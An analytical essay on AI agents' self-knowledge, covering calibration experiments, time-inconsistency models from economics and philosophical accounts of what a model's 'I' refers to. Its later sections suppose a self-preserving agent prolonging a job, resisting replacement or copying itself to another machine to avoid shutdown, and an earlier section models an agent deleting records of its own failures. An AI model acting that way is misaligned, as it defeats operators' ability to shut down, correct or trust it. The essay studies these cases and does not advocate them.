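An agent can be reasonably good at discriminating between problems it can and can't solve even when its forecasts are terribly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. They removed those that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's forecasts averaged 62%, but it settled only 9 of the 87, or 10%. Forecasting 50% for every problem would have been more accurate. Still, its AUROC was 0.71, slightly better than the 80% self-test's. It settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70.

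Whether this ranking is useful depends on the stakes. If a success earned $100 and a failure cost $150, attempting even the top 17 problems would lose about $91 per problem, so the model should decline them all. If a success still earned $100 but a failure cost only $15 of computing time, attempting all 87 would lose about $3 per problem, while attempting the top 17 would make about $12 per problem. Khaitan and colleagues recommend using the forecasts to decide which problems to try first. That seems right, though the evidence includes only nine successes, some of which shared a method of proof.

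### Choosing contracts

Better forecasts earn an agent more only if it acts on them. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this in an experiment much like the $100 example. They offered models short programming contracts that paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. Each model went through 512 sequences of nine contracts. For each contract in turn, it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether it had earned or lost money. Half the contracts were within the model's ability, so a model that accepted everything would break even on average, while one with perfect self-knowledge could accept only that half and average 50 cents per contract offered.

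The models were instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, but every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline more, and from the fifth contract on it accepted about half, which is the right number, so its profits rose. Profits also rose sharply for the other Sonnet models and for GPT-4.5.

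These gains came with little or no improvement in discrimination. This is consistent with the earlier conclusion that calibration can be worth nothing without discrimination, because the models could already tell easy contracts from hard ones to some extent. Like the agent that rated its unsuitable jobs at 70%, they had been accepting both. Once they became more cautious, they declined the contracts they had already rated lower.

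The models' decisions were mostly consistent with their forecasts. Barkan and colleagues found that each model accepted contracts above some threshold and declined the rest, and that the models were generally reluctant to take risks. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) reports similar consistency when models decided whether to send patients to emergency care. Generally, between 80% and 100% of a model's decisions followed from its own stated probabilities and a single threshold. The poor choices about contracts therefore seem to come from bad forecasts rather than an inability to use them.

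The experiment probably makes self-assessment look easier than it is. For most of the models, each contract was for a task that either all the tested models had solved or all had failed. A model could do well by recognising which tasks were hard for models in general, without knowing anything about itself in particular. The team also switched off the models' private reasoning so that the models couldn't solve the task while making the forecast.

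### Bidding against a price

An agent that bids for work has to turn its forecast of success into a price, and *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) explains why a client would want agents that do this well. Suppose a finished job is worth $100 to a client. A cheap agent costs $10 to run and can do 40% of jobs, a better one costs $40 and can do 80%, and their chances of success are independent. Always using the better agent gives the client an average of $40 per job, and running both on every job gives $38. If each agent knows in advance which jobs it can do and bids only on those, at a price that just covers its cost, the average rises to $64.80. The cheap agent then does 40% of the jobs, the better one does another 48%, and neither attempts the 12% that both would fail.

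Their experiment took away the assumption of perfect self-knowledge. Six models forecast their success and computing costs on 93 software repairs. Fradkin and Krishnan then calculated the lowest payment at which each model would expect to break even, given a $2 penalty for failure:

bid = (computing cost + 2(1 − p)) / p

A model won the job if its bid was below a limit drawn at random between $0 and $1. The six models succeeded on 75% to 81% of the repairs, but their average forecasts ranged from 61% to 93%.

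GPT-5.2 won only 5.4% of its auctions because it was underconfident. It completed 81% of the repairs but forecast 63% on average. Leaving out computing costs, a forecast of 63% leads to a bid of $1.16, which is above any possible limit. At its true success rate of 81%, the bid would have been about 48 cents, which wins roughly half the time. Gemini 3 Pro Preview completed the same share of repairs, forecast 93%, and won 85% of its auctions.

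GPT-5.2 made less than a cent per task, but would have made 39 cents if it had predicted exactly which repairs it could complete. Gemini's reported profit of 30 cents per task looks too high, so the win rates are better evidence than the profits. If Gemini had won 85% of the auctions regardless of whether it could do the work, penalties would have cost it about 33 cents per task and left it with less than 7 cents. Its forecasts can't explain the difference between that and the reported 30 cents, because they were less accurate than giving its average success rate every time.

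Fradkin and Krishnan also gave each model a summary of its record on the other tasks, including its pass rate and its usual confidence. Calibration error fell by about 40%, but average profit went from 8.5 cents to 8.2. This is roughly what we would expect from the $100 example. The summary gave the models their average performance, but they still couldn't predict which repairs they would get wrong.

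Costs were even harder to forecast than success. The typical estimate of the tokens a repair would take was 2% of the number the model used. This mattered little in the auction, where computing was cheap compared with the $2 penalty, but it would matter a great deal if the billing agent quoted a fixed price for moving several years of records.

### A simulated labour market

An agent that works repeatedly in one market can also use knowledge of its skills to decide what to improve. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that agents in labour markets will need metacognition, which it defines as assessing themselves, understanding the task and evaluating their own strategies. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) tests whether such reasoning helps agents succeed in a simulated market.

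In each round, an agent either bids on jobs or trains one of its skills. It can see everyone's reputation and who won recent jobs, but not its rivals' bids or anyone's true skill, including its own. Clients choose bidders by price and reputation. Good work improves an agent's reputation, but each job pays a flat fee.

Eight language models and two fixed strategies competed over 100 rounds. The open model GPT-OSS-120B earned the most, $727, and GPT-5 came second with $703. Llama 4 Maverick earned $212, less than either fixed strategy. Low prices seem to have helped GPT-OSS-120B a lot, since its winning bids averaged 55% of the client's budget. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 each spent fewer than 3% of rounds training.

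Chiu and colleagues then had another language model score the agents' written reasoning for metacognition, such as noticing that a run of lost bids meant an agent was less competitive than its reputation suggested. These scores correlated with earnings at 0.74, after allowing for differences between models. Since higher earnings might lead to more sensible-looking reasoning, rather than the reverse, the team also tested the effect of prompting. Agents told to assess themselves averaged a 14.8% market share, compared with 10.2% for agents without those instructions. Instructions to think about rivals or to plan ahead helped somewhat less.

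This is decent evidence that thinking about its own position helps an agent compete, but weaker evidence for the value of accurate self-knowledge. The team didn't measure whether the instructions made the agents' beliefs about their skills more accurate, and the instructions could have helped by making the agents price more carefully. The skills in the main runs were also simulated numbers, so no model had to judge what it could really do. And because an agent gains market share by taking it from competitors, the advantage could disappear if every agent had the same instructions.

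### Whether newer models do better

Newer and more capable models don't consistently know their abilities better. On 1,140 programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that more capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, but there was no such trend in the Llama or GPT families. In the experiment with nine contracts, more capable models generally learned more from experience, yet Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. On longer software tasks, models that reasoned before acting were no better at forecasting their success than models that didn't.

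A model can also become less overconfident just by getting better at the work. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, compared the large model GLM-5.2 with two small ones on 100 tasks that involved typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2's success rate was 73%, and the small models' rates were 55% and 42%. They overestimated their success by 13, 22 and 38 percentage points respectively, which implies average forecasts of about 86%, 77% and 80%. The forecasts differ much less than the success rates, so most of the difference in overconfidence comes from what the models could do. On one task from a harder set, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

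This also helps to explain why overconfidence returns when capable models take on harder work. Gemini 3 Pro forecast 93% success on the repairs in MarketBench and achieved 81%, but on Kaddour's tasks it forecast 99% and achieved 22%. The two teams asked for forecasts in different ways, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a model with good self-knowledge should have lowered its forecast on the harder set. As developers improve an agent, it will probably be offered harder jobs, and it won't be able to tell from its record on the old ones which new ones to decline.

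## Predicting one's own later choices

The billing agent can know that it is able to check all the records without knowing whether it will choose to. If it promised a full check when it bid for the job, it was predicting that it would still choose to do one on the last night. Levi denied that an agent can assign probabilities to the act it is deciding on now, but he allowed that it can predict its later choices.

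The earlier and later agent can still agree when new information changes the later agent's choice. If the client announces on the last night that it no longer needs half of the records, the agent stops checking those, as it would have planned to do if it had known. A change in preferences is harder to plan for. The agent wants a full check when it bids but wants to stop on the last night, which is when the decision is made. The bidding agent is then like a player in a game who has to predict another player's move and can influence it only through that player's options, incentives or beliefs.

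### Strotz's problem

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who makes the best possible plan for spending his money over time will keep to it if nothing unexpected happens. He concluded that the person generally won't, because of how people discount the future. A man may care more about drinking champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday, a reason that has the same force in March as in August. But if he cares less about it because it is a long way off, the weight he gives it will change as the date approaches.

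Only one pattern of discounting by distance avoids the problem. Let λ(d) be the weight an agent gives to a reward d days away, with λ(0) = 1. A plan made today compares rewards 10 and 11 days away by the ratio λ(11)/λ(10). Ten days later, the agent compares the same two rewards by the ratio λ(1)/λ(0). If it is never to change its mind, this ratio must be the same constant, k, for every pair of consecutive days, so

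λ(d) = kᵈ

People tend to give too much weight to whatever is close in time. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) give the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February, almost everyone would choose the seven hours, but when April 1 arrives, most people would put the work off until April 15.

A constant discount rate, which a designer could give a software agent, may be less natural than it looks. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that a truly forward-looking agent cares about its overall well-being in all future periods, not just its momentary pleasures, and that such an agent is necessarily inconsistent over time. Suppose an agent's well-being today is today's pleasure, plus half of tomorrow's well-being, plus a fifth of the well-being of the day after.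 Tomorrow's pleasure gets a weight of 0.5. The next day's pleasure gets 0.2 directly and 0.25 through tomorrow's well-being, for a total of 0.45, or 90% of the weight on tomorrow's. By tomorrow, that 90% will have fallen to 50%. An update to an agent's training or instructions could also change its preferences, whatever its discount rate.

Strotz describes two strategies for a person who notices the problem. One is precommitment, which means removing a later option or attaching a penalty to it. For example, Strotz chose to receive his salary over twelve months rather than nine, although he lost interest by doing so. The other is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those the person will actually carry out. Strotz thinks precommitment is better when nothing is uncertain. He suggests that people don't use it more because they are unsure about their future tastes and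 opportunities, and are willing to give something up to stay flexible.

He concludes that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals," and compares them to brothers who share an estate. Each year the oldest brother divides the income and then dies, and the next oldest takes over. If the oldest knows his successor has different favourites, he can set up a trust that nobody can revoke, or give his own favourites extra while he still can.

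### Naive and sophisticated agents

O'Donoghue and Rabin compare two kinds of agent with the same changing preferences. A naive agent expects to keep to its plans. A sophisticated agent correctly foresees when it won't. Leaving out any long-run discounting, both value the future as

value today = (reward today) + β × (sum of later rewards)

where β is below one. In the main examples β is 1/2, so any later reward counts half, however far away it is.

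Suppose you have one free cinema ticket, which you can use on any of the next four Saturdays. The films showing are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to you, in that order, so the best choice is to wait for the last one.

| Week | Value of going now | Value of waiting, as the naive agent sees it | Value of waiting, as the sophisticated agent sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 (week 4) | 2.5 (week 2) |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (week 4) | 4 (week 3) |
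| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (week 4) | 6.5 (week 4) |

The naive agent waits for two weeks because it expects to hold out for the last film. In week three it prefers 8 now to half of 13, so it goes. The sophisticated agent reasons backwards. It knows that it would give in during week three, so in week two it would choose 5 now over half of 8. In week one it therefore chooses 3 now over half of 5 and goes to the mediocre film. The sophisticated agent gets 3 and the naive agent gets 8, even though the sophisticated agent has the better self-model.

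A smaller error than the naive agent's can lead to the same behavior. An agent that believes its later selves will count future rewards at more than 8/13 (about 62%) of their full value will predict that they will wait for the last film, so it will act exactly as the naive agent does.

A binding commitment reverses the result. In week one, a ticket valid only in week four is worth 6.5 to both agents. The sophisticated agent would give up the mediocre film for it and so see the film worth 13. The naive agent wouldn't pay extra for the restriction, because it thinks it will wait anyway. Accurate self-prediction therefore does harm here only when the agent can't commit itself in advance.

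Software could provide such commitments to people as well. Schrage, in *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, argues that an agent working for a person always ends up serving one of that person's several selves. In his example, a finance chief tells an agent to flag any supplier renewal above 5% and then, at 11 p.m., orders it to push one through. The agent records the conflict and raises it for a decision instead of obeying or refusing. This is much weaker than a binding commitment, and Schrage gives no formal model of it, but it makes sense given Strotz's point about uncertainty, since the finance chief may be tired or may have learned something after setting the rule.

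### When foresight helps

The film is pleasant now and any cost comes later, but foresight usually helps when the cost comes first. Suppose you must write a report on one of the same four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The best time is week one, when you miss only the mediocre film. The naive agent puts the report off each week, because missing next week's film always seems less bad than missing today's, and it ends up missing the film worth 13. The sophisticated agent knows that in week three it would put the report off until week four. In week two it would therefore weigh a loss of 5 now against half of 13 later, and write the report then. Knowing this, it can safely put the report off in week one, and it loses 5 instead of 13.

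Checking records is more like writing the report than seeing the film, so the billing agent would probably gain from knowing that it procrastinates.

Even a slight bias towards the present can cause a large loss. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that if no single reward or cost is larger than X, the total loss can come arbitrarily close to 2X for a naive agent facing immediate costs or a sophisticated agent facing immediate rewards. The naive agent makes many small delays, believing each will be the last. The sophisticated agent gives in a little earlier because it expects to give in later anyway, and these steps add up. When the naive agent faces immediate rewards or the sophisticated agent faces immediate costs, each makes only one mistake, and the loss shrinks to zero as the bias does.

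These results depend on doing something exactly once. Suppose three films, worth 6, 11 and 21, are shown in successive weeks, and an agent must use two tickets in different weeks. The naive agent goes in week one, planning to save the other ticket for week three, but uses it in week two. The sophisticated agent foresees this and skips week one, which leaves it two tickets for two weeks, so it sees films worth 32 in total instead of 17. With only one ticket, it would have gone in week one, and its foresight would have been a handicap.

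Foresight can also make an agent look foolish. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe an agent that must act exactly once, in one of three periods. Acting in the first period brings no reward and a later cost of 1. Acting in the second brings an immediate reward of 5 and a later cost of 8, and acting in the third brings a reward of 1 at no cost. The sophisticated agent acts in the first period. It would prefer to act in the third, but it knows that it would give in during the second and lose 3 overall. Someone who didn't know about its self-control problem might conclude that it had overlooked a free reward.

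### Choosing not to know

An agent that can't bind its later self may still be able to control what that self knows. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic ignorance as a self-disciplining device*, consider an agent that repeatedly decides whether to consume something that may harm it later. The agent can learn about the harm for free, but sometimes does better to stop learning.

Suppose the billing agent can save $3 now by skipping a check, but skipping it may lead to an error that costs $10 later. The chance of an error is either 40% or 90%, and the agent thinks these are equally likely. When the time comes, it will count the later cost at half, so it will skip the check if it thinks the risk is below 60%. Ahead of time, it wants to skip the check only if the risk is below 30%.

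If the agent learns nothing, it estimates the risk at 65% and does the check. It also does the check if it learns that the risk is 90%, but if it learns that the risk is 40%, it skips the check and loses an average of $1 that its earlier self wanted to save. Free and accurate information therefore costs the earlier agent 50 cents on average.

At the last moment, however, the agent would like to look, because it then expects to gain 50 cents on that job from knowing. It holds back because its successors would know too. Suppose there is always an 80% chance of another such job, so that it expects four more. If it looks, each of these costs it an expected 25 cents after halving, for a total of $1. It is therefore better off not looking, and so is each successor. If the agent knew which job was the last, this restraint would fail, as in the film example. It would look on the last job, so it would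 have no reason to hold back on the job before that, and so on back to the first.

Carrillo and Mariotti's result depends on the agent being time-inconsistent and unable to commit. Learning the true risk wouldn't hurt an agent that gave later costs their full weight, because it would do the check at either level of risk. It also wouldn't hurt an agent that could bind itself to check. Ignorance also helps only when the true risk is likely to fall in the range where the earlier and later selves disagree, which here is between 30% and 60%. If the lower risk were 20%, both selves would want to skip the check in that case, so the agent should find out the true risk.

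People also seem to use ignorance as an excuse to indulge, whereas Carrillo and Mariotti's agent uses it to abstain. In an experiment with restaurant-style meals, *Strategic self-ignorance* reports that 58% of subjects chose to ignore free information about calories, and that this led those at risk to eat significantly more. An observer therefore can't tell whether an agent is disciplined from the fact that it avoids information about itself.

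### Confidence as motivation

Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-confidence and personal motivation*, argue that confidence in their abilities is valuable to people with imperfect willpower because it makes them try harder.

Suppose a task takes $4 worth of effort and pays $10 later if it succeeds. When the time comes to act, the agent values the later payment at half, so it tries only if it thinks its chance of success is above 80%. Beforehand, it wants its later self to try whenever the chance is above 40%. If it thinks the chance is 50%, it won't attempt a task that it earlier wanted to attempt.

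The earlier agent might prevent this by deleting its record of failures. Suppose that for half of its tasks, the agent has failed at something similar before and has a 50% chance of success. For the other half, it hasn't, and its chance is 90%. The table shows its average profit per task, without the halving.

| What happens to the failures | Estimated chance when the record shows none | Average profit |
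|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps them | 90% | $2.50 |
| It deletes them, and its later self doesn't suspect | 90% | $3.00 |
| It deletes them, and its later self knows that it does | 70% | $0 |

In the last case a clean record is uninformative, so the agent gives up even when it has never failed. It could delete some failures and still have reason to continue, because a clean record implies a chance above 80% as long as the agent deletes fewer than one in three. *Self-Confidence* (2000), an earlier version of the work, similarly found that positive thinking can make people better off but can also be self-defeating. In that model, the same person can also settle into more than one stable combination of memory habits, confidence and behaviour.

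The argument assumes that the agent is biased towards the present. Without that bias, it would try whenever its chance was above 40%, so it would earn the full $3 with honest records. Bénabou and Tirole also assume that ability and effort are complementary, meaning that effort pays off more for an able agent. If ability could replace effort, confidence would reduce effort instead. For example, a billing agent that was sure its entries were right the first time would see less reason to check them.

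This does little to justify the overconfidence of the language models that Barkan and colleagues tested, because more confidence would have led the models to accept even more bad contracts.

### Acting to find out what one is like

An agent may also do something partly because of what it will later infer about itself from having done it. Bodner and Prelec developed this idea, known as self-signalling. An agent presumably knows why it is acting, so it seems to have nothing to learn from the action. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and personal rules*, address this problem by assuming that people remember what they did better than they remember their motives and feelings at the time.

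Suppose the billing agent will later remember whether it checked the records but not how much it disliked checking. A diligent agent dislikes a night of checking as much as losing $1, and a lax one as much as losing $4. Being certain later that it is diligent is worth $3 to either. If the agent will later treat having checked as proof of diligence, that $3 is enough to make a diligent agent check but not a lax one. Only diligent agents then check, so the inference is correct.

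If a lax agent disliked checking only as much as losing $1.20, it would be tempted to check too. Once both kinds of agent check, checking is no longer evidence of diligence, so an agent that started with even odds still thinks it has a 50% chance of being diligent, a belief worth $1.50 to it. But it would take a skipped night as proof that it was lax, so both kinds keep checking unless it becomes too unpleasant. Bénabou and Tirole think personal rules can become too rigid in this general way, and give miserliness, workaholism and anorexia as examples.

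If the agent remembered its motives perfectly, it would learn nothing from its acts and would have no extra reason to check. The extra reason also depends on the agent caring what it is like, either for its own sake or because the belief will affect its later choices. O'Donoghue and Rabin make a related point about patience. An agent can treat the fact that it waited last week as evidence that it will wait next week only if it doesn't already know how strong its bias is.

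Most of the experimental support comes from studies of people avoiding bad news about themselves. *Self-image and strategic ignorance in moral dilemmas* describes two experiments in which subjects could find out how their choice would affect someone else's payoff. Many chose to find out only after they had made an ethical decision, and some paid not to know. This is what one would expect if they wanted to avoid testing their own generosity, but it doesn't show that their memories work as the theory assumes.

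A language-model agent that begins each session by reading notes from earlier ones could satisfy the assumption about memory fairly well. The notes would record what it did, but any reasons they included might be wrong or incomplete.

### Distrust that confirms itself

If an agent predicts its later choices from its past ones, either a good or a bad forecast can come true. The psychiatrist George Ainslie calls this process recursive self-prediction and bases his account of self-control on it. Suppose a night of checking costs the billing agent $3 now and saves it $4 later, which it values at only $2 now, so tonight's check isn't worth doing on its own. But suppose the agent believes it will also check on the next three nights if it checks tonight, and not otherwise. Each later night is worth a net $1, or 50 cents after halving, which raises the value of checking tonight to $2 + $1.50 = $3.50.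 That is more than the $3 cost, so the agent checks, and goes on to check on the later nights as it predicted. If it instead expects to skip the later nights whatever it does tonight, it skips tonight as well, and that forecast also comes true.

The forum post *Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents* examines how an agent can get stuck with a bad expectation about its own later choices. It treats the agent at each moment as a separate "temporal instance" and calls the agent locally rational if every instance does the best it can, given what it believes its successors will do. In one example, Dean thinks of himself as hard-working and stays up late every night. He would get more done if he slept, but he doesn't believe he would work hard tomorrow even if he went to bed early. Since he never goes to bed early, he never gets evidence that could prove him wrong.

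In the post's formal example, an agent keeps to a poor routine because it expects its successors to punish any departure from it forever. Suppose a gruelling routine is worth 1 a day and a sensible one 2, and each day counts 90% as much as the day before. The gruelling routine is then worth 10 in total, and the sensible one 20. But if the agent expects that a single sensible day would make it give up for good, that day is worth 2 and everything after it is worth nothing, so it sticks to the gruelling routine. Because it never departs from that routine, its beliefs about what it will do are all correct.

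The post acknowledges an obvious weakness in this example. If the agent did try a sensible day, the next instance would have no reason to give up, since it could have a sensible day too, so the threat works only as long as nobody tests it. Game theorists usually rule out such threats by requiring each player's strategy to be a best response after any sequence of moves, including mistakes. The post replies that people do sometimes carry out punishments that hurt themselves, and that an agent which deeply distrusted itself might do the same. This is possible, but Dean's kind of distrust seems more likely, because it requires only that he never run the experiment.

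The post's proposed remedy is an identity, roughly a self-model that each instance respects and expects the others to respect. A recovering alcoholic, for example, refuses a drink because she is someone who doesn't drink, without working out how one drink would change her forecasts of her later drinking. The post compares such an identity to a Schelling fence, a conspicuous line that people can hold to without negotiating over it, and suggests that relying on one would take less computation than modelling every later self. This conjecture has not yet been proved.

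A reader of the post argues that it underestimates the pressure towards consistency. An agent that makes plans needs a stable self-model as a reference point, and consistent behaviour makes its future actions easier to predict, so agents should tend to become more predictable than the analysis of equilibria suggests. This seems right about why a stable self-model is useful, but a stable model can still be a bad one. Dean's is extremely stable, and to escape, he has to be willing to act against it for one night and record what happens.

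### Why others want a stable self

The pressure to be consistent can also come from other people. Ross (2006), in *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves*, holds that individuals aren't born with selves. Like Dennett, he takes a self to be a kind of story, and he thinks its function is to make a person predictable to others and to themselves. People need this because they must constantly coordinate without knowing exactly what the others want. They also can't keep their dealings separate. Friends and colleagues who see how you treat a stranger learn something about how you will treat them.

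It therefore makes sense not to rely on people with very unstable selves. Ross argues that this gives everyone a reason to keep the people around them stable by rewarding consistency and punishing inconsistency. These rewards and punishments give a person who might have drifted from one plan to another a reason not to. In Strotz's terms, other people supply some of the penalties that a precommitment needs. A promise to a client can work the same way if the client can penalize the agent for breaking it.

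As an agent's self becomes more settled, the agent sends clearer signals to partners but adapts less well to new situations. Ross describes the midlife crisis as an attempt to reverse part of this settling. People regret the possibilities that their stories have closed off and try to withdraw from some of their commitments, but because the commitments depend on one another, they also lose things they meant to keep. People call those who achieve total consistency boring or obsessive, so that isn't the aim either.

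Ross proposes a way of building models but does not test one. His account is more convincing on why others would reward a stable self than on whether selves originated this way. It suggests why an agent might keep to a routine that isn't the best one for it. Clients who know that the billing agent always checks every record can plan around that, and they may prefer this agent to one that usually finds a better method but sometimes skips checks. They will want the same from whatever version replaces it next month. Whether the present version has its own reason to care what its replacement does depends on whether it counts that replacement as itself.

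## Where an agent draws the boundary of itself, and how that changes its interests

Suppose the billing agent tells the firm, "I will finish by Friday." On Wednesday the company operating the agent closes the session in which the agent wrote this, and on Thursday a newer model takes over the job under the same name, with the same tools and notes. If the records aren't ready on Friday, whether the agent has broken its promise depends on what "I" referred to. Whether the agent had any reason of its own to mind the change also depends on this.

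Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, warns that one name and one "I" on a screen can cover a trained model, several running processes, a store of memories and the software that connects them. He argues that before asking whether an AI fears being shut down, one has to say which process "it" refers to and which later process would count as the same one. He adds that "I" may refer to a service, a session or a character even if nothing there feels anything.

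### Four things "I" could mean

When a language-model agent writes "I", there are at least four candidates for what the word refers to:

- The instance, which is one running copy of the model with the text of its conversation so far.
- The weights, which are the trained numbers that all copies of the model share.
- The persona, such as a careful clerk called Heron.
- The whole system, which includes the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions.

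| If "I" means | What would end it | Who has to finish by Friday |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | The end of the session, even if the job is done | That copy, or nobody if the operator closes it |
| The weights | Deletion of every copy, or perhaps retraining | Every copy, including those that know nothing of the job |
| The persona | Instructions or training that change the character | Whatever next speaks as Heron |
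| The whole system | Loss of its memory and tools | The system, even with a new model inside it |

An agent that tried to preserve itself would therefore act differently depending on what it counted as itself, even though it could write "I don't want to be shut down" in all four cases. If it counted itself as the instance, finishing the job would end it, so it would have a reason to make the job last. If it counted itself as the weights, it could let any session close but might resist being replaced by the newer model. If it counted itself as the persona, it could accept the newer model as long as the developers had trained it to be Heron. If it counted itself as the whole system, it would treat the model as a replaceable part and put more effort into protecting its notes.

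An agent can keep a promise to finish by Friday only if it still exists on Friday, has a record of the promise and can do the work. The instance may not last that long. The weights will, but they don't change during a conversation, so they hold no record of what any copy has promised. The persona can't do the work without a system to run it. Only the whole system is likely to meet all three conditions, so the client has most reason to hold the system to the promise. But the operator can replace the system's parts one at a time, which makes it less clear whose track record the client should rely on.

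### Chalmers on what people talk to

Philosophers have mostly asked instead which of these things, if any, has something like a mind. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talking to a language model are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He calls it a quasi-agent because its behaviour can be interpreted as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it has them. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him granting that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map meets this low standard.

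Chalmers reaches this answer by ruling out others, and *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises his reasons. He rules out the model, meaning its design and weights, because it is an abstract object that needn't be running anywhere. It also stays the same while a conversation develops, and it behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. He rules out the hardware because one reply may come from a data centre in New York and the next from one in Texas, while each machine handles many conversations at once.

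This leaves the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. But an operator can also switch models mid-conversation, for example by sending a hard question to a slower model that reasons first. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation's history from the one before, so that the speaker survives the switch.

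Chalmers compares threads to the characters in the television series *Severance*, who have separate selves at work and at home. If personal identity follows memory, as he is inclined to think, each character's body houses two people. Similarly, one set of weights would house as many speakers as it has conversations. The comparison also illustrates a problem with promises. If your work self promises to finish a report over the weekend, your home self won't know about it.

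The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting speaker in a conversation with an AI is an illusion. He argues that each step of the conversation is a separate event, connected to the next only by the transcript and the similarity of the weights. Part of his case is that the steps may happen in different cities. That seems a weak reason, because an online shopping cart is real enough to hold your purchases even if several machines handle it in turn.

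Beckmann and Butlin reply that more than the transcript connects the steps. As the network processes each token, it stores numbers that represent the token in context, then uses the relevant ones when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Birch could answer that the transcript and weights already determine these numbers, so another machine with the same weights can rebuild them. But a different model would compute different numbers, so a change of model breaks the links even if the user doesn't notice. This supports Beckmann and Butlin's preference for the virtual instance over the thread.

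Congdon expects that a reply would stay coherent even if two models took turns writing each token, though he hasn't tried it. If he is right, a coherent conversation is poor evidence that a single individual produced the replies. That is acceptable to the billing firm, because a series of different models could still deliver the records it needs by Friday if their work stayed coherent.

### Role play

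Personas make an agent's boundary harder to draw. Beckmann and Butlin describe an early account, by Murray Shanahan and others, in which a language model can play any of a wide range of characters. This account separates the model, which is very unlike a person, from the characters, which are short-lived products of role play. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan (2024) asks whether it could ever make sense to talk about consciousness in such agents if what they do can be seen as "merely" role play.

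On this account, an agent that pleads not to be shut down may be continuing the text as a frightened character would, which is a reason not to infer fear from the plea. The plea still matters because an agent with access to the firm's computers could also act as the character would by copying itself to another machine to avoid being shut down, which would leave a real copy there.

Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that characters may have minds of their own. They begin with two people playing Dungeons and Dragons, one as a queen and the other as a bard. Attributing beliefs to the queen and the bard helps to predict the game, but attributing beliefs to the two players predicts it better, so there are only two minds at the table. In a conversation with a language model, they think, there may be no better explanation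 than one that attributes beliefs to the character. Describing what the assistant believes and wants works well for predicting what it will say next, while describing the model's billions of calculations is hopeless for that purpose.

They follow Dennett, who holds that a pattern is real if describing it is more efficient than listing every underlying detail. They locate the character in the exchange between user and model, so it can survive a change of model. They present this as a plausible position and don't try to prove Dennett's standard. The position makes promises awkward, because the client helps to sustain the character whose promise it is.

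Congdon's objection to Chalmers also applies here. A user can tell the model to act as a villain, and its apparent beliefs reverse at once, or tell it to behave as a Python interpreter, and the conversational partner disappears. He doubts that something so easy to displace is a psychological state. But some personas are less fragile than others. Beckmann and Butlin point to models that became broadly malicious after training on insecure code, and to directions in the activations that organise character traits. They therefore propose two further candidates for the individual, one tied to a persona within a single conversation and one tied to a persona of the model as a whole.

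They also accept that there may be no single answer that is correct for every purpose, and report Shanahan's suggestion that what "I" refers to may vary with context. That seems right for the billing agent. "I can't open this file" is probably about the system and its tools, while "I said on Monday that the totals were wrong" is about the thread. The firm can ask for a contract that names who must finish the job before philosophers agree on what "I" refers to.

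### Sen's objection to a single ranking

Defining what "I" refers to doesn't determine what the agent cares about. The billing agent could consider itself a single instance and still care about its replacement. Economists usually describe what an agent cares about by ranking the possible outcomes and then assigning each a number. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and we set the value of A at 1 and C at 0. If the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B is worth 0.7.

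The economist Amartya Sen attacked this picture of a person in *Rational Fools* (1977). *AI and the Sense of Self* (Srinivasa and Deshmukh, 2022) repeats his joke about two people who care only about their own gain. A traveller asks the way to the railway station. The other man points to the post office instead and asks him to post a letter on the way. The traveller agrees, planning to open the envelope and look for valuables. Real strangers generally trust each other more than this. The paper says Sen concluded that a ranking of choices is too simple to capture our sense of who we are.

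The joke works only against selfish rankings, and the traveller could have an unselfish one that puts honesty above theft. The better objection is that a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. It may record that a man gives honest directions but not whether he cares about strangers or fears being caught. A ranking that covered enough situations would separate the two cases, since only the man who fears being caught would lie when nobody could find out, but it still wouldn't explain why the two men differ. Srinivasa and Deshmukh try to supply part of the explanation by modelling whose interests an agent treats as its own.

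### The elastic self

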